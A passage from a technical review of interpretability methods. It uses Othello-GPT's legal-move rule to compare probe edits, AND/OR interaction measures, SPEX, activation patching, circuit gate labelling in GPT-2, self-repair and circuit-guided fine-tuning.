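In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin tried more ambitious edits on a similar network trained on five million random games. In one example, changing two discs at a single layer removed nearly all the probability from the newly illegal moves and gave the newly legal ones about equal shares. Baldwin also reports nearly ideal results from placing a disc on an empty square, even though such a disc contradicts the list of moves.

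Other edits also changed neighbouring squares. In one case, changing A1 from white to black should not have affected the legal moves, but it also turned B2 black on the internal board, and the network gave B4 a low probability. This prediction was correct for the board the network now represented, but not for the one Baldwin intended.

This happens because the probe's vectors overlap. If one square has vector w and another has vector v, adding αw changes the second square's score by αw · v, which is zero only if the vectors are at right angles. Baldwin found that neighbouring squares tend to have more similar vectors. When an experimenter edits several squares, the unwanted changes add up and are likely to be largest near the edited squares. The squares involved in silencing lines, B1, B2 and A2, are all next to one another. Baldwin considers it clearly infeasible to flip ten or more discs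 with separate edits, but gives no measurements to support this.

Baldwin's alternative is to replace the whole board at once. If the matrix W contains the probe's weights, Wx gives its scores for the activations x. Baldwin chose the scores y for every square of the desired board and calculated new activations with the pseudoinverse W⁺, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix isn't square:

x′ = W⁺y

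This accounts for the overlaps because it solves for all the squares together. It also overwrites all 512 activations, including any information that the board probe doesn't capture.

Baldwin tested about 28,000 such replacements, overwriting the activations for one game with the board from another. The network gave illegal moves the least probability when the replacement came after layer 4 or 5. When it came earlier, the network mostly restored the original board from the list of moves. When it came later, the activations lacked intermediate results the network needed to choose a move. In Baldwin's example of a replacement after layer 4, the network clearly separated legal from illegal moves, but the probabilities were uneven.

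In principle, this method could present any combination of discs to the network in a single query. But Baldwin's replacement boards came from real games, so the results don't show whether the method would work on the stripped-down boards that the search requires.

### Errors during the search

Even rare errors matter when each query changes many squares. Nanda and colleagues' average of 0.02 errors implies that at most 1% of single erasures gave a wrong list of moves. If each erased disc independently had a 1% chance of causing an error, erasing 20 discs would cause one about 18% of the time. For their colour changes, the upper limit is 5% per disc, and at that rate ten changes would cause an error about 40% of the time. Spillover could raise these figures, though many errors would affect moves other than the one under study.

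A wrong answer can also mislead the rest of the search. If the network wrongly appears to reject E3 after an erasure, the experimenter puts an irrelevant disc back and reports a set that is too large. If it wrongly appears to accept E3, the experimenter permanently removes a necessary disc. Repeating the query doesn't help, because the network gives the same output each time, but the experimenter can ask the same question in another game, with a different edit strength or at a different layer.

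Query learning can work even when some answers are missing or wrong. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* describes an algorithm that learns a monotone DNF exactly when half of the membership queries go unanswered, with an expected number of queries on the order of mn². An experimenter could use this by treating borderline scores as missing answers. Angluin and several co-authors later extended such results to wrong answers, for monotone DNF formulas with a finite number of exceptions. Both results also rely on equivalence queries, so an experiment on a network would need a substitute for them.

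An experimenter could also use duality to keep the edits small. The search for E3 erases up to six of the seven discs at once. Erasing every single disc and every pair instead would take 7 + 21 = 28 queries, ten more than the original search, but would never change more than two squares at a time. This would reveal the four breaking pairs, whose minimal hitting sets are {C3, D3} and {E4, E5}. Two further queries, each keeping only one of these sets, would confirm that the sets are sufficient. The approach becomes less attractive as the number of lines grows, because a move with eight complete lines has no breaking set smaller than eight.

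Small edits also help because they rarely leave White without a legal move. Othello-GPT can't predict a forfeited turn, and its probabilities over 60 squares must add up to one. If White has no legal move, some squares still get a substantial probability, and E3 could be one of them. Three queries in the 18-query search leave White with no legal move, including the one that leaves only E5 on the board. Only one of the 28 small edits does so, by erasing White's only two discs, C3 and E5. The other three breaking pairs leave C5 legal, so the network can assign probability to that square instead. Baldwin's network avoids this problem because its vocabulary includes a token for passing.

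## Measuring joint effects by masking combinations of inputs

In a search for sufficient sets, each test shows whether the network still predicts a move, and the result determines which board to test next. Other methods mask many combinations of elements, sometimes every combination, and record a numerical score from the network each time. Masking an element means replacing it with an uninformative value, such as a filler token in place of a word. These methods then split the scores into separate effects for single elements, pairs and larger groups. The elements are usually parts of the input, but the same arithmetic works for squares on an internal board.

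### AND effects and OR effects

Let v(T) be the score when only the elements in the set T are present and the experimenter masks the rest. The AND interaction of a group S is the part of the score that appears only when every member of S is present:

I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here |S| is the number of elements in S. For a pair, the formula gives v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅), which is what the pair adds beyond its members' separate contributions. Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi. In *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, Li and Zhang (2023) explain that it is appealing for networks because it is the only measure of this kind whose values, summed over all the groups inside T, always equal v(T).

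An OR interaction appears as soon as any member of the group is present. In Li and Zhang's example, a review describes a film as "boring and disappointing", and either word is enough to make the verdict negative. If N is the set of all elements and N∖T is everything except T, the formula for a nonempty group is:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(N∖T), summed over every subset T of S

The AND formula varies which elements are kept, and the OR formula varies which are masked. An OR is false only when all its elements are missing, so it is the negation of an AND over missing elements. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, note that an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction if the masked and unmasked states are swapped. The OR formula has a minus sign because masking removes the effect.

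For the move E3 after C4, C3 and D3, let the score be 1 if it is legal and 0 if not, and let masking a disc mean removing it from the board.

| Group of discs | AND effect | OR effect |
|---|---|---|
| C3 and D3 (the left line) | +1 | 0 |
| E4 and E5 (the downward line) | +1 | 0 |
| Each of the four pairs with one disc from each line | 0 | +1 |
| Each of the four groups of three | 0 | −1 |
| All four | −1 | +1 |

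Each complete line contributes +1. When both lines are complete, their contributions add up to 2, so the group of four discs has an effect of −1 to bring the score back to 1. The OR form needs nine terms to describe the same scores. The three other discs on the board belong to no group with a nonzero effect of either type. Dividing each AND effect equally among the discs in its group gives every disc in the two lines its Shapley value, 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

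### Reading the rule from the terms

The smallest groups with a nonzero AND effect are the two lines, which are the minimal sufficient sets. The smallest groups with a nonzero OR effect are the four minimal breaking sets. The same correspondence holds for any monotone rule, so an analyst can recover the rule by discarding every group that contains a smaller group with a nonzero effect.

Without that step, the list of effects is a poor statement of the rule. Suppose that k lines with no discs in common support a move, and let L₁ be 1 if the first line is complete and 0 otherwise, and so on. Then:

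legal = 1 − (1 − L₁)(1 − L₂)…(1 − Lₖ)

Multiplying this out gives one AND term for every nonempty combination of the k lines, or 2ᵏ − 1 terms, with a plus sign if the number of lines is odd and a minus sign if it is even. Eight lines produce 255 terms, all of size 1, so ranking them by size would not bring the eight lines to the top. The OR form can have far more terms. Three full-length lines from a corner give seven AND terms but 127³, or about two million, OR terms.

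Using AND and OR effects together doesn't solve the problem, because the legality rule is an "or" of "ands", while an AND effect describes one "and" and an OR effect describes an "or" of single elements. For E3, no mixture of the two types has a smaller total size than the three AND terms. If one mask covered a whole line, a single OR effect would be enough, but the experimenter would have to know the lines in advance.

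This also happens outside Othello. *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (2026) points out that majority votes and other threshold rules also have very many nonzero dividends, so the number of terms is not a good measure of how simple a rule is.

### How many terms trained networks need

In experiments, a few terms are often enough to describe a trained network's output. Much of the evidence comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested three language models on 1,000 sentences. They selected ten words from each sentence, which allows 1,024 AND effects, and counted the effects at least 5% as large as the largest. The average count was about 29 for OPT-1.3B, 51 for LLaMA-7B and 30 for Aquila-7B.

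Ren and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the number of terms under three conditions. Groups above a certain size must have no effect. The average score must not fall as more elements are present. The average score with m′ elements present must also be at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m present, for some constant p, so that masking doesn't reduce the score too quickly. The limits averaged between 184 and 293 terms for the three language models, which is loose but far below 1,024. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the second condition, and the others had somewhat more terms.

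The third condition excludes the rule for E3. One disc alone never makes E3 legal, so the average score with one disc present is zero, which is too small for any value of p. The same is true of any yes-or-no rule in which every "and" has at least two conditions. Such a rule can still have a short list of terms, as E3's does, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Ren and colleagues list a large "or" as an exception. A network that recognizes sky from any one of many blue patches would have a large number of AND effects, although a single OR effect would describe it.

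*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, August 2026) contains the group's latest results. It uses AND and OR effects together and replaces the third condition with a requirement that the average score change smoothly as the number of elements grows.

| Task | Networks | Elements per input | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|---|
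| Image recognition | VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet | 10 patches | 2,048 |
| Text generation | Qwen2.5, distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, from 0.5 to about 14 billion parameters | 10 words or phrases | 2,048 |
| Recognition of 3D shapes | PointNet | 9 regions | 1,024 |

The average number of salient effects ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across networks and did not depend much on network size. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the scores on all masked versions of an input using only the 100 largest effects, with an R² of 0.997. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that these effects account for, so 1 is a perfect match.

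Many effects also recur across inputs, as they should if they reflect a general rule. A list of 100 effects covered 83.0% of the salient effects in photographs of people wearing glasses and 68.7% of those in 3D models of motorbikes.

These results are less conclusive than they appear from the R². Ten elements are a small part of most inputs. For images, Zhang and colleagues chose the ten patches with the strongest activations and left the others visible. For text, they picked meaningful phrases by hand. One hundred effects is also a lot for describing 1,024 scores, and the fitting procedure favours short lists. A comparison with untrained networks would help show how much of the sparsity comes from learning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND and OR effects are not the only possible description of what a network has learned.

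### The split between AND and OR

Anyone who uses both types of effect has to decide how much of each score to explain with each type. Li and Zhang write the two parts as:

v_and(T) = v(T)/2 + p(T)

v_or(T) = v(T)/2 − p(T)

They calculate the AND effects from the first part and the OR effects from the second, then adjust p(T) for every masked version to minimize the sum of the effects' absolute values, which pushes many effects to zero. They also let the reconstructed scores deviate slightly from the real ones, because fitting the noise would take extra terms. The effect of a ten-element group combines 1,024 scores, so independent errors in those scores make its typical error 32 times that of a single score.

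Different splits can describe the same function perfectly. Chen and colleagues give the example:

f = x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + (x₄ OR x₅)

Each x is 0 or 1, so a product of them is an AND. One description has three AND effects and one OR effect. Another has six AND effects and no OR effect, since x₄ OR x₅ equals x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅. Preferring the smaller total selects the first description.

Chen and colleagues ran the procedure twice on the same sentence and the same sentiment classifier, a version of the language model BERT, starting from different values of p. The two lists of the 100 strongest effects overlapped by only 21%. The total that the procedure minimizes is a convex function of p, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Therefore, either very different splits are almost equally good, or at least one run stopped too early.

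Chen and colleagues address this problem by analysing several networks trained for the same task and favouring effects that the networks share. This makes the results more consistent, and shared effects may well be more useful for understanding the task. But someone who wants to know what rule one particular network follows also needs the effects specific to that network.

### The masking value

The row from A1 shows how much the masking value matters. B1 and C1 hold opposing discs, D1 holds the player's own, and E1 is empty. If masking empties a square, the only AND effect is +1 for all three discs together, which is the correct board pattern. If masking changes a disc's colour, there are three effects: +1 for B1 alone, −1 for B1 and C1, and +1 for all three. Each list of effects exactly reproduces all eight scores in its own experiment, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the masking value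 was a good choice.

Words and image patches have no obvious equivalent of an empty square. Zhang and colleagues replace a word's internal representation with a fixed baseline and move the points of a masked 3D region to the centre of the object. Other researchers replace a word with an unknown-word token or blur part of an image. These methods define "absent" differently, and any of them may produce inputs unlike those the network was trained on.

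The choice of score can also add irrelevant terms to the list of effects. Zhang's group usually scores a prediction by its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the prediction's probability. The log odds of E3 depend on how many other moves are legal, so a square that affects only those other moves would appear in the list, as in the saliency maps.

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can still alter the measured effects. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, changed details of multiple-choice prompts, such as "Answers" to "ANSWERS", and measured the joint effects of words in the question and options. In their case studies, between 60% and 80% of the salient effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's answer stayed the same. For example, the joint effect of "NOT",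 "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

The largest 3% to 5% of effects still closely matched the model's scores. A short, accurate list for one prompt is therefore not necessarily a rule the model follows on other prompts. Some of the instability may come from the extraction procedure, since Chen and colleagues got different lists without changing the input.

### Longer inputs

Testing every combination takes 1,024 runs for ten elements but about 10³⁰ for 100. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid this by assuming that only a few joint effects are large. They describe the scores with a Fourier transform:

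score = Σ F(S) × (−1)^(number of masked members of S), summed over every group S

Each coefficient F(S) measures how strongly the score depends on whether the number of masked inputs in S is even or odd. These coefficients are harder to interpret than AND effects, but their noise doesn't grow with the size of S. A simple formula converts them into AND effects.

SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps:

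1. It chooses a structured set of masks that sorts the coefficients into 256 buckets and reveals only the sum in each bucket. If few coefficients are large, many buckets contain just one of them.
2. It repeats the runs with systematic changes to the masks. These flip a coefficient's sign in a pattern that depends on which elements are in its group. An error-correcting code, of the type that recovers garbled digital messages, identifies the group from this pattern.
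3. It subtracts each coefficient it has identified from the other buckets that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its bucket, so the process repeats.

Kang and colleagues do this with three independent sets of buckets. In total, SPEX needs about 31,000 runs for 100 elements and 43,000 for 1,000. For very short inputs, testing every combination takes fewer runs than SPEX. The table compares its accuracy on film reviews with that of the better of two methods that score each word separately.

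| Words in the review | R² for SPEX | R² for separate word scores | Average number of coefficients in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 370 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 118 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 100 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |

On two question-answering tasks, R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.87. In one example with 128 sentences, the three sentences with the strongest joint effect were the three that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

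Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when a group has a large Fourier coefficient, most of the groups formed by removing one member do too. Decision trees suit this structure because they split on one element and then on others that matter in combination with it. ProxySPEX runs the network on random masks, trains a collection of trees to predict the scores, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients are enough to match the accuracy of the full collection. In tests on inputs of 256 to 512 words, 64 to 128 sentences, and 60 to 85 image patches and words, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate than a method without joint effects.

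At E3, overdetermination leaves a greedy search on the full board with no starting point, but random masks help. On a random board, D3 matters if C3 is present and the downward line is broken, which happens 3/8 of the time. A decision tree can therefore start with D3 and find C3 next. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that ProxySPEX does worse when a group has a large coefficient but its smaller subgroups do not.

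A summary with a high R² can still misrepresent overdetermination. Suppose we summarize the rule for E3 by giving each line its own contribution and adding the two. The best such summary predicts a score of 0.06 with no complete line, 0.81 with one and 1.56 with two. According to this summary, breaking one of two complete lines would cut the score almost in half, but it actually changes nothing. The summary's R² is still 0.86, higher than SPEX achieves on long reviews, because R² is based on the average error and both lines are complete in only one of the 16 combinations. Zhang and colleagues' fitting procedure is stricter because it limits the error for every combination, but their R² for the 100 largest effects is again an average.

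### Masking internal features

Two networks that give the same score for every masked input have the same AND and OR effects, even if they work differently inside. Butler and colleagues describe their method as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, before other research investigates how the model uses them. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage because, in their view, joint effects belong to the network as a whole and carry over between models in a way individual neurons don't.

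Masking Othello-GPT's input would miss some of the relevant discs. For example, when the input is the three moves C4, C3 and D3, the downward line from E3 consists of discs on E4 and E5. These discs are on the board from the start and never appear in the list of moves, so masking moves cannot remove them. The vocabulary also has no filler token, and dropping a move would swap the colours of all later moves. The experimenter would have to mask squares on the internal board instead.

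Researchers can also mask components of the network. Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. They took three neighbouring layers at a time, or 96 heads, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions for each of 5,000 subsets. They then used ProxySPEX to decide which heads to keep. On other questions, the reduced model did better than one whose heads were chosen by their separate effects. Joint effects between heads in the same layer were much stronger in the deepest layers than in the first layers.

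This experiment measures average accuracy over many questions, so two heads that can substitute for each other on only a few questions might show little joint effect. Masking neurons for a single Othello position would test this more directly. If one neuron responds to the left line from E3, another responds to the downward line, and either is enough to make the network predict the move, each should have an AND effect of +1 and the pair an effect of −1. These effects would show that the neurons are interchangeable in this position, but not which board pattern each one detects.

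## Corrupting and restoring components in language models

Language models have too many components to test every combination, so most experiments change one component at a time. The usual technique, activation patching, replaces a component's activation with the one from a run on a second prompt. For example, the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" name different landmarks but share their language, grammar and type of question. Swapping activations between the two runs therefore identifies components that process the landmark, whereas setting a component to zero could also disrupt how the model handles the features the prompts share.

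### Noising and denoising

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Both need a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. Noising copies a component's activations from the corrupted run into the clean run, and tests whether the component is necessary by checking if the answer breaks. Denoising copies them from the clean run into the corrupted run, and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer.

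In their example, components A and B feed a third component, C, and only C feeds the output. If C needs both A and B, noising any of the three breaks the answer. Denoising only A or only B does not restore the answer, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. If either A or B is enough for C, noising finds only C, because noising one of A and B leaves the other intact, while denoising finds all three.

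Denoising can also restore an answer without showing where it came from. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head (a unit that moves information between words) copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score for "Prize" when both words are there. Noising identifies the two words, the head and the neuron, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects the presence of both words.

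### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the difference between corrupting and restoring components to label a network's connections. They work with circuits, which are sets of components and connections that account for a model's performance on a task. Connections that lead into the same component form a gate. In an AND gate, the receiving component affects the output only if all its inputs are intact. In an OR gate, one intact input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount.

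They built each gate in a tiny transformer with two attention heads, whose constant outputs add up to x. Both heads output 1 in the AND and OR gates. In the ADDER gate, one head outputs 1 and the other outputs 1.5.

| Gate | Receiver's activation | Neither head intact | One head intact | Both heads intact | Effect of noising one head | Effect of denoising one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
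| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | max(0, x) | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 or −1.5 | +1 or +1.5 |

The rule for sorting connections follows from the last two columns. Chen and colleagues search for the circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They label a connection AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and ADDER if both do.

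They tried this with three existing methods for finding circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output, corrupting one connection at a time and leaving it corrupted if the output barely changes. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others stay intact. EdgePruning learns which connections to keep by adjusting a mask over all of them together.

With noising, EAP finds none of the inputs to an OR gate. ACDC finds one, because once it has corrupted the others, the last one becomes necessary. EdgePruning also tends to keep one, since a second input would make the circuit larger without improving it. Which input remains depends on the search order in ACDC and on the mask's starting values in EdgePruning.

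This partial success makes the sorting rule mislabel some connections. ACDC's noising search finds one input of a two-input OR gate, and the denoising search finds it too, so the rule labels it ADDER. The gate would therefore come out as one OR connection and one ADDER connection. A two-input AND gate would similarly come out as one AND connection and one ADDER connection, because ACDC's denoising search finds one of its inputs. EAP avoids these errors because its noising search misses every input of an OR gate and its denoising search misses every input of an AND gate.

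### Results on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the approach on GPT-2 small with three tasks:

| Task | Clean prompt | Correct continuation | Change in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | The second "John" becomes "Alice" |
| Greater than | The war lasted from 1517 to 15 | 18 or higher | 1517 becomes 1501 |
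| Agreement | Many girls insulted | themselves | "girls" becomes "girl" |

To check the labels, the researchers removed one or two connections of the same type from a component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They repeated this 30 times for each receiving component, on the indirect object task only. For AND gates, removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one, as expected if the first removal already disables the gate. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. The labelling partly guarantees the OR result, since a connection gets that label only if the noising search missed it. The AND and ADDER results are more informative because the labelling never compares one removal with two.

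Researchers judge a circuit partly by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the model's output on its own. They also judge its completeness, which Chen and colleagues measure by removing the circuit and seeing how badly the rest of the model performs. The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate, because removing that connection is enough to disable the gate.

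Removing a circuit found by a combined search, which adds up the noising and denoising effects, did more damage than removing an ordinary noising circuit of the same size. The comparison used circuits with 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 connections, and the difference was largest for EAP.

The combined search also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections that differed between each pair. For indirect object circuits with 5,000 connections, the combined search reduced the average difference by about 510 connections with EdgePruning, 127 with ACDC and 15 with EAP. The small reduction with EAP fits the explanation that ordinary searches give inconsistent results when they choose arbitrarily among the inputs of an OR gate, since EAP makes no such choice.

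Faithfulness hardly improved, except with EAP, whose noising circuits had contained no OR gates. Circuits from denoising alone were less faithful than either of the others. Chen and colleagues concede that the small improvement makes it difficult to show that their circuits are better than existing ones, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. But their theory predicts this result, since one input from each OR gate is enough for faithfulness. The small improvement matters less to someone who wants to know the model's rule. In Othello, a circuit containing only one of the two lines that make E3 legal could be perfectly faithful in that position and still omit half of the explanation.

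The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER connections that didn't fit in the denoising circuit, and the rule mislabels them as AND. If the denoising circuit is much larger, the rule mislabels ADDER connections as OR. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 connections with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 and found the least mislabelling when the sizes were about equal, so they assume equal sizes throughout.

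This assumption can produce wrong counts. If two circuits are the same size, the number of connections found only in the first must equal the number found only in the second. The rule would then give equal numbers of AND and OR connections for any network, even one made almost entirely of ANDs. The proportions also vary with the search method. ACDC gives similar numbers of all three types, while EdgePruning gives mostly ADDERs.

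Chen and colleagues compared the gates that ACDC found for the indirect object task with the component roles that Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified in 2022, when they traced GPT-2's circuit for the task. In this circuit, some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. OR gates almost always joined components with the same role, such as several heads that detect repetition and feed the same later head. AND gates mostly joined components with different roles, which suggests that the later component needs both kinds of information. ADDER gates often combined early and late layers, and one ADDER gate connected the three name movers to the output. ADDER gates also contributed the most to the output.

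### Two lines that escape both tests

Chen and colleagues' analysis assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, because further gates in between make the effects hard to separate. The rule for E3 has a second level of gates, since either of two pairs of discs (D3 and C3, or E4 and E5) makes the move legal. Neither corrupting one disc in the intact position nor restoring one in the fully corrupted position changes the output, so the sorting rule would discard all four discs as irrelevant.

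ACDC does find some of the discs, because it keeps each change that has no effect while it tests the next disc. Suppose it tests the discs in the order D3, C3, E4, E5. The noising search corrupts D3 and C3 without effect, and E4 and E5 are then both necessary for E3 to be legal. The denoising search starts with all four discs corrupt. Restoring D3 has no effect, so it stays restored. Restoring C3 as well would make E3 legal, so the search records C3 and corrupts it again. On the other line, it likewise leaves E4 restored and records E5.

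| Disc | Found by noising | Found by denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | No | No | None |
| C3 | No | Yes | OR |
| E4 | Yes | No | AND |
| E5 | Yes | Yes | ADDER |

The four discs have equivalent roles in the rule, yet each gets a different label, regardless of the order. Noising correctly finds a minimal sufficient set, {E4, E5}, and denoising correctly finds a minimal breaking set, {C3, E5}. The error comes from classifying individual discs by comparing the two sets. Recovering the rule would require a complete list of either the minimal sufficient sets or the minimal breaking sets.

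Measuring intermediate results is another solution. If the network has one neuron for each line, noising one disc at a time while measuring that line's neuron reveals the "and". Restoring either neuron in the fully corrupted run should then bring back E3, which reveals the "or".

Pythia 70M, a small language model, can continue numbered lists. An earlier circuit for this task included a sparse feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but did not show what activates it. Mueller used the activation of this intermediate feature as the outcome to explain, instead of the model's answer. The new circuit ran from features for specific numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

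Corrupting fewer squares can also help. If the corrupted board differs from the intact one only at D3 and E4, restoring either disc makes E3 legal, so denoising finds both. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploratory work, partly because they make denoising more sensitive. But the experimenter would first have to find such a pair of boards.

### Backup heads and self-repair

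Redundancy in language models first attracted attention through the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues found that when they ablated GPT-2's name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to do the same job. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described a similar "Hydra effect", in which later components made up for about 70% of the loss after they removed whole layers. Researchers now call this behaviour self-repair.

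*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups work. The intact model scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the other name. Removing the three name movers reduces this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

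Denoising copies a component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, so a backup that is dormant in the clean run contributes little. Denoising can therefore find two components that are active together but miss one that becomes active only when another fails. For this reason, the comparison between backups and OR gates suggested by Heimersheim and Nanda is loose.

To find dormant backups, Gong and colleagues remove the known components first. They measure the effect of removing each of the other heads with the name movers present and again with them absent, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In GPT-2, their ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used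 only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

Gong and colleagues test completeness differently from Chen and colleagues. They remove the name movers from both the full model and the circuit, and compare how much the margin changes in each. The two changes differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups and by 0.24 after they added the eight top-ranked heads. The evidence beyond this task is weaker. Adding heads chosen this way beat adding random heads in all eight other models they tested, but it beat adding the next heads of the same type, a stronger comparison, in only five.

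Self-repair also occurs in ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured both how much a head adds directly to the score of the correct next word and how much that score falls when they replace the head's output. If the head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, sometimes more than making up for the head's lost contribution.

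Much of this repair involves no backup component. Before computing the final scores, the model rescales its activations according to their overall size. Removing a head often makes them smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of self-repair. Rescaling does not explain GPT-2's backup name movers, which Gong and colleagues identified even more reliably when they held the rescaling fixed.

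*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the indirect object task to two heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. When the name movers are missing, these heads attend less to that name and suppress it less. This is a logical NOT, which has no equivalent among AND, OR and ADDER gates.

Two other studies suggest that the amount of redundancy depends on the model and the task. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examines a model whose neurons are replaced by units that perform explicit logical operations. Switching off the unit that separates grammatical words from content words had almost no effect on predictions. But removing the whole direction that carries this distinction, which removes the distinction from every unit at once, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. By contrast, *Where Animacy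 Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a search for backups in four models found almost nothing after their circuits for telling living from nonliving things were removed, although the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

### Whether GPT-2's OR gates are overdetermined

Mueller remarked in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Chen and colleagues later reported OR gates, which are better candidates for this than backup heads, because backup heads become important only after the main heads fail. The denoising search shows that each of an OR gate's inputs already carried a useful signal in the intact run, and the noising search shows that the model could do without any one of them.

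These results still don't demonstrate that the rule labels connections correctly. A connection passes the denoising test if restoring it changes the output noticeably, even if it doesn't restore the full effect. Suppose two components each add 0.8 to a receiver whose activation cannot exceed 1. Removing one lowers the activation by 0.2, while restoring one raises it by 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule would label both connections OR, although neither is sufficient for the full activation. A stronger test would record the receiver's activation on individual prompts with neither input intact, with each one alone and with both. GPT-2 small is also tiny by current standards.

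In the experiment that changed "Scar" to "Simba", Yavuz looked for non-overlapping groups of neurons that could each change the model's preferred answer. Among the questions where patching all 12 neurons changed the answer, such groups existed for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. These groups are breaking sets, and separate breaking sets do not imply redundancy. If an answer depends on both A and B, changing either one breaks it, although neither can replace the other. Such groups were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, as expected, since a weaker preference is easier to reverse.

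### Using the gates to study fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues suggest using the gates to resolve conflicts between tasks. Suppose one task needs a connection that another task needs removed. If the connection is one of several inputs to an OR gate in the first task, the model can lose it without harming that task. *CLUE* (2025) applies this idea to unlearning, which trains a model to lose one ability while keeping others.

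Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, used the gates to study Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning. They wanted to test the common practice of finding the components that matter for a task and training only those. They translated the circuits for different tasks into logical clauses and used a solver to find the smallest group of clauses that could not all be true. They measured conflict by the size of this group.

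In Mistral-7B, training 800 components from the arithmetic circuit while trying to preserve performance on science questions worked better than training the whole model and led to less conflict. However, it was no better than training 800 random components. The circuit gave some advantage when the model had to forget biological knowledge. The error rate on the unwanted task, used to measure forgetting, reached 73.6% with the circuit's components and 71.6% with random ones. When the model had to forget how to continue repeated sequences, the error rates were 95.5% and 95.2%.

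They attribute this to circuits moving during training, especially the parts in attention heads. The circuits moved even when the model had answered every training example correctly at the start. Knowledge tasks rely more on neurons, whose place in the circuit changes less. To test this explanation, they chose components from the circuit that existed after ordinary fine-tuning and trained the original model again. This gave clearly better results on arithmetic, but a developer would not have that circuit in advance.

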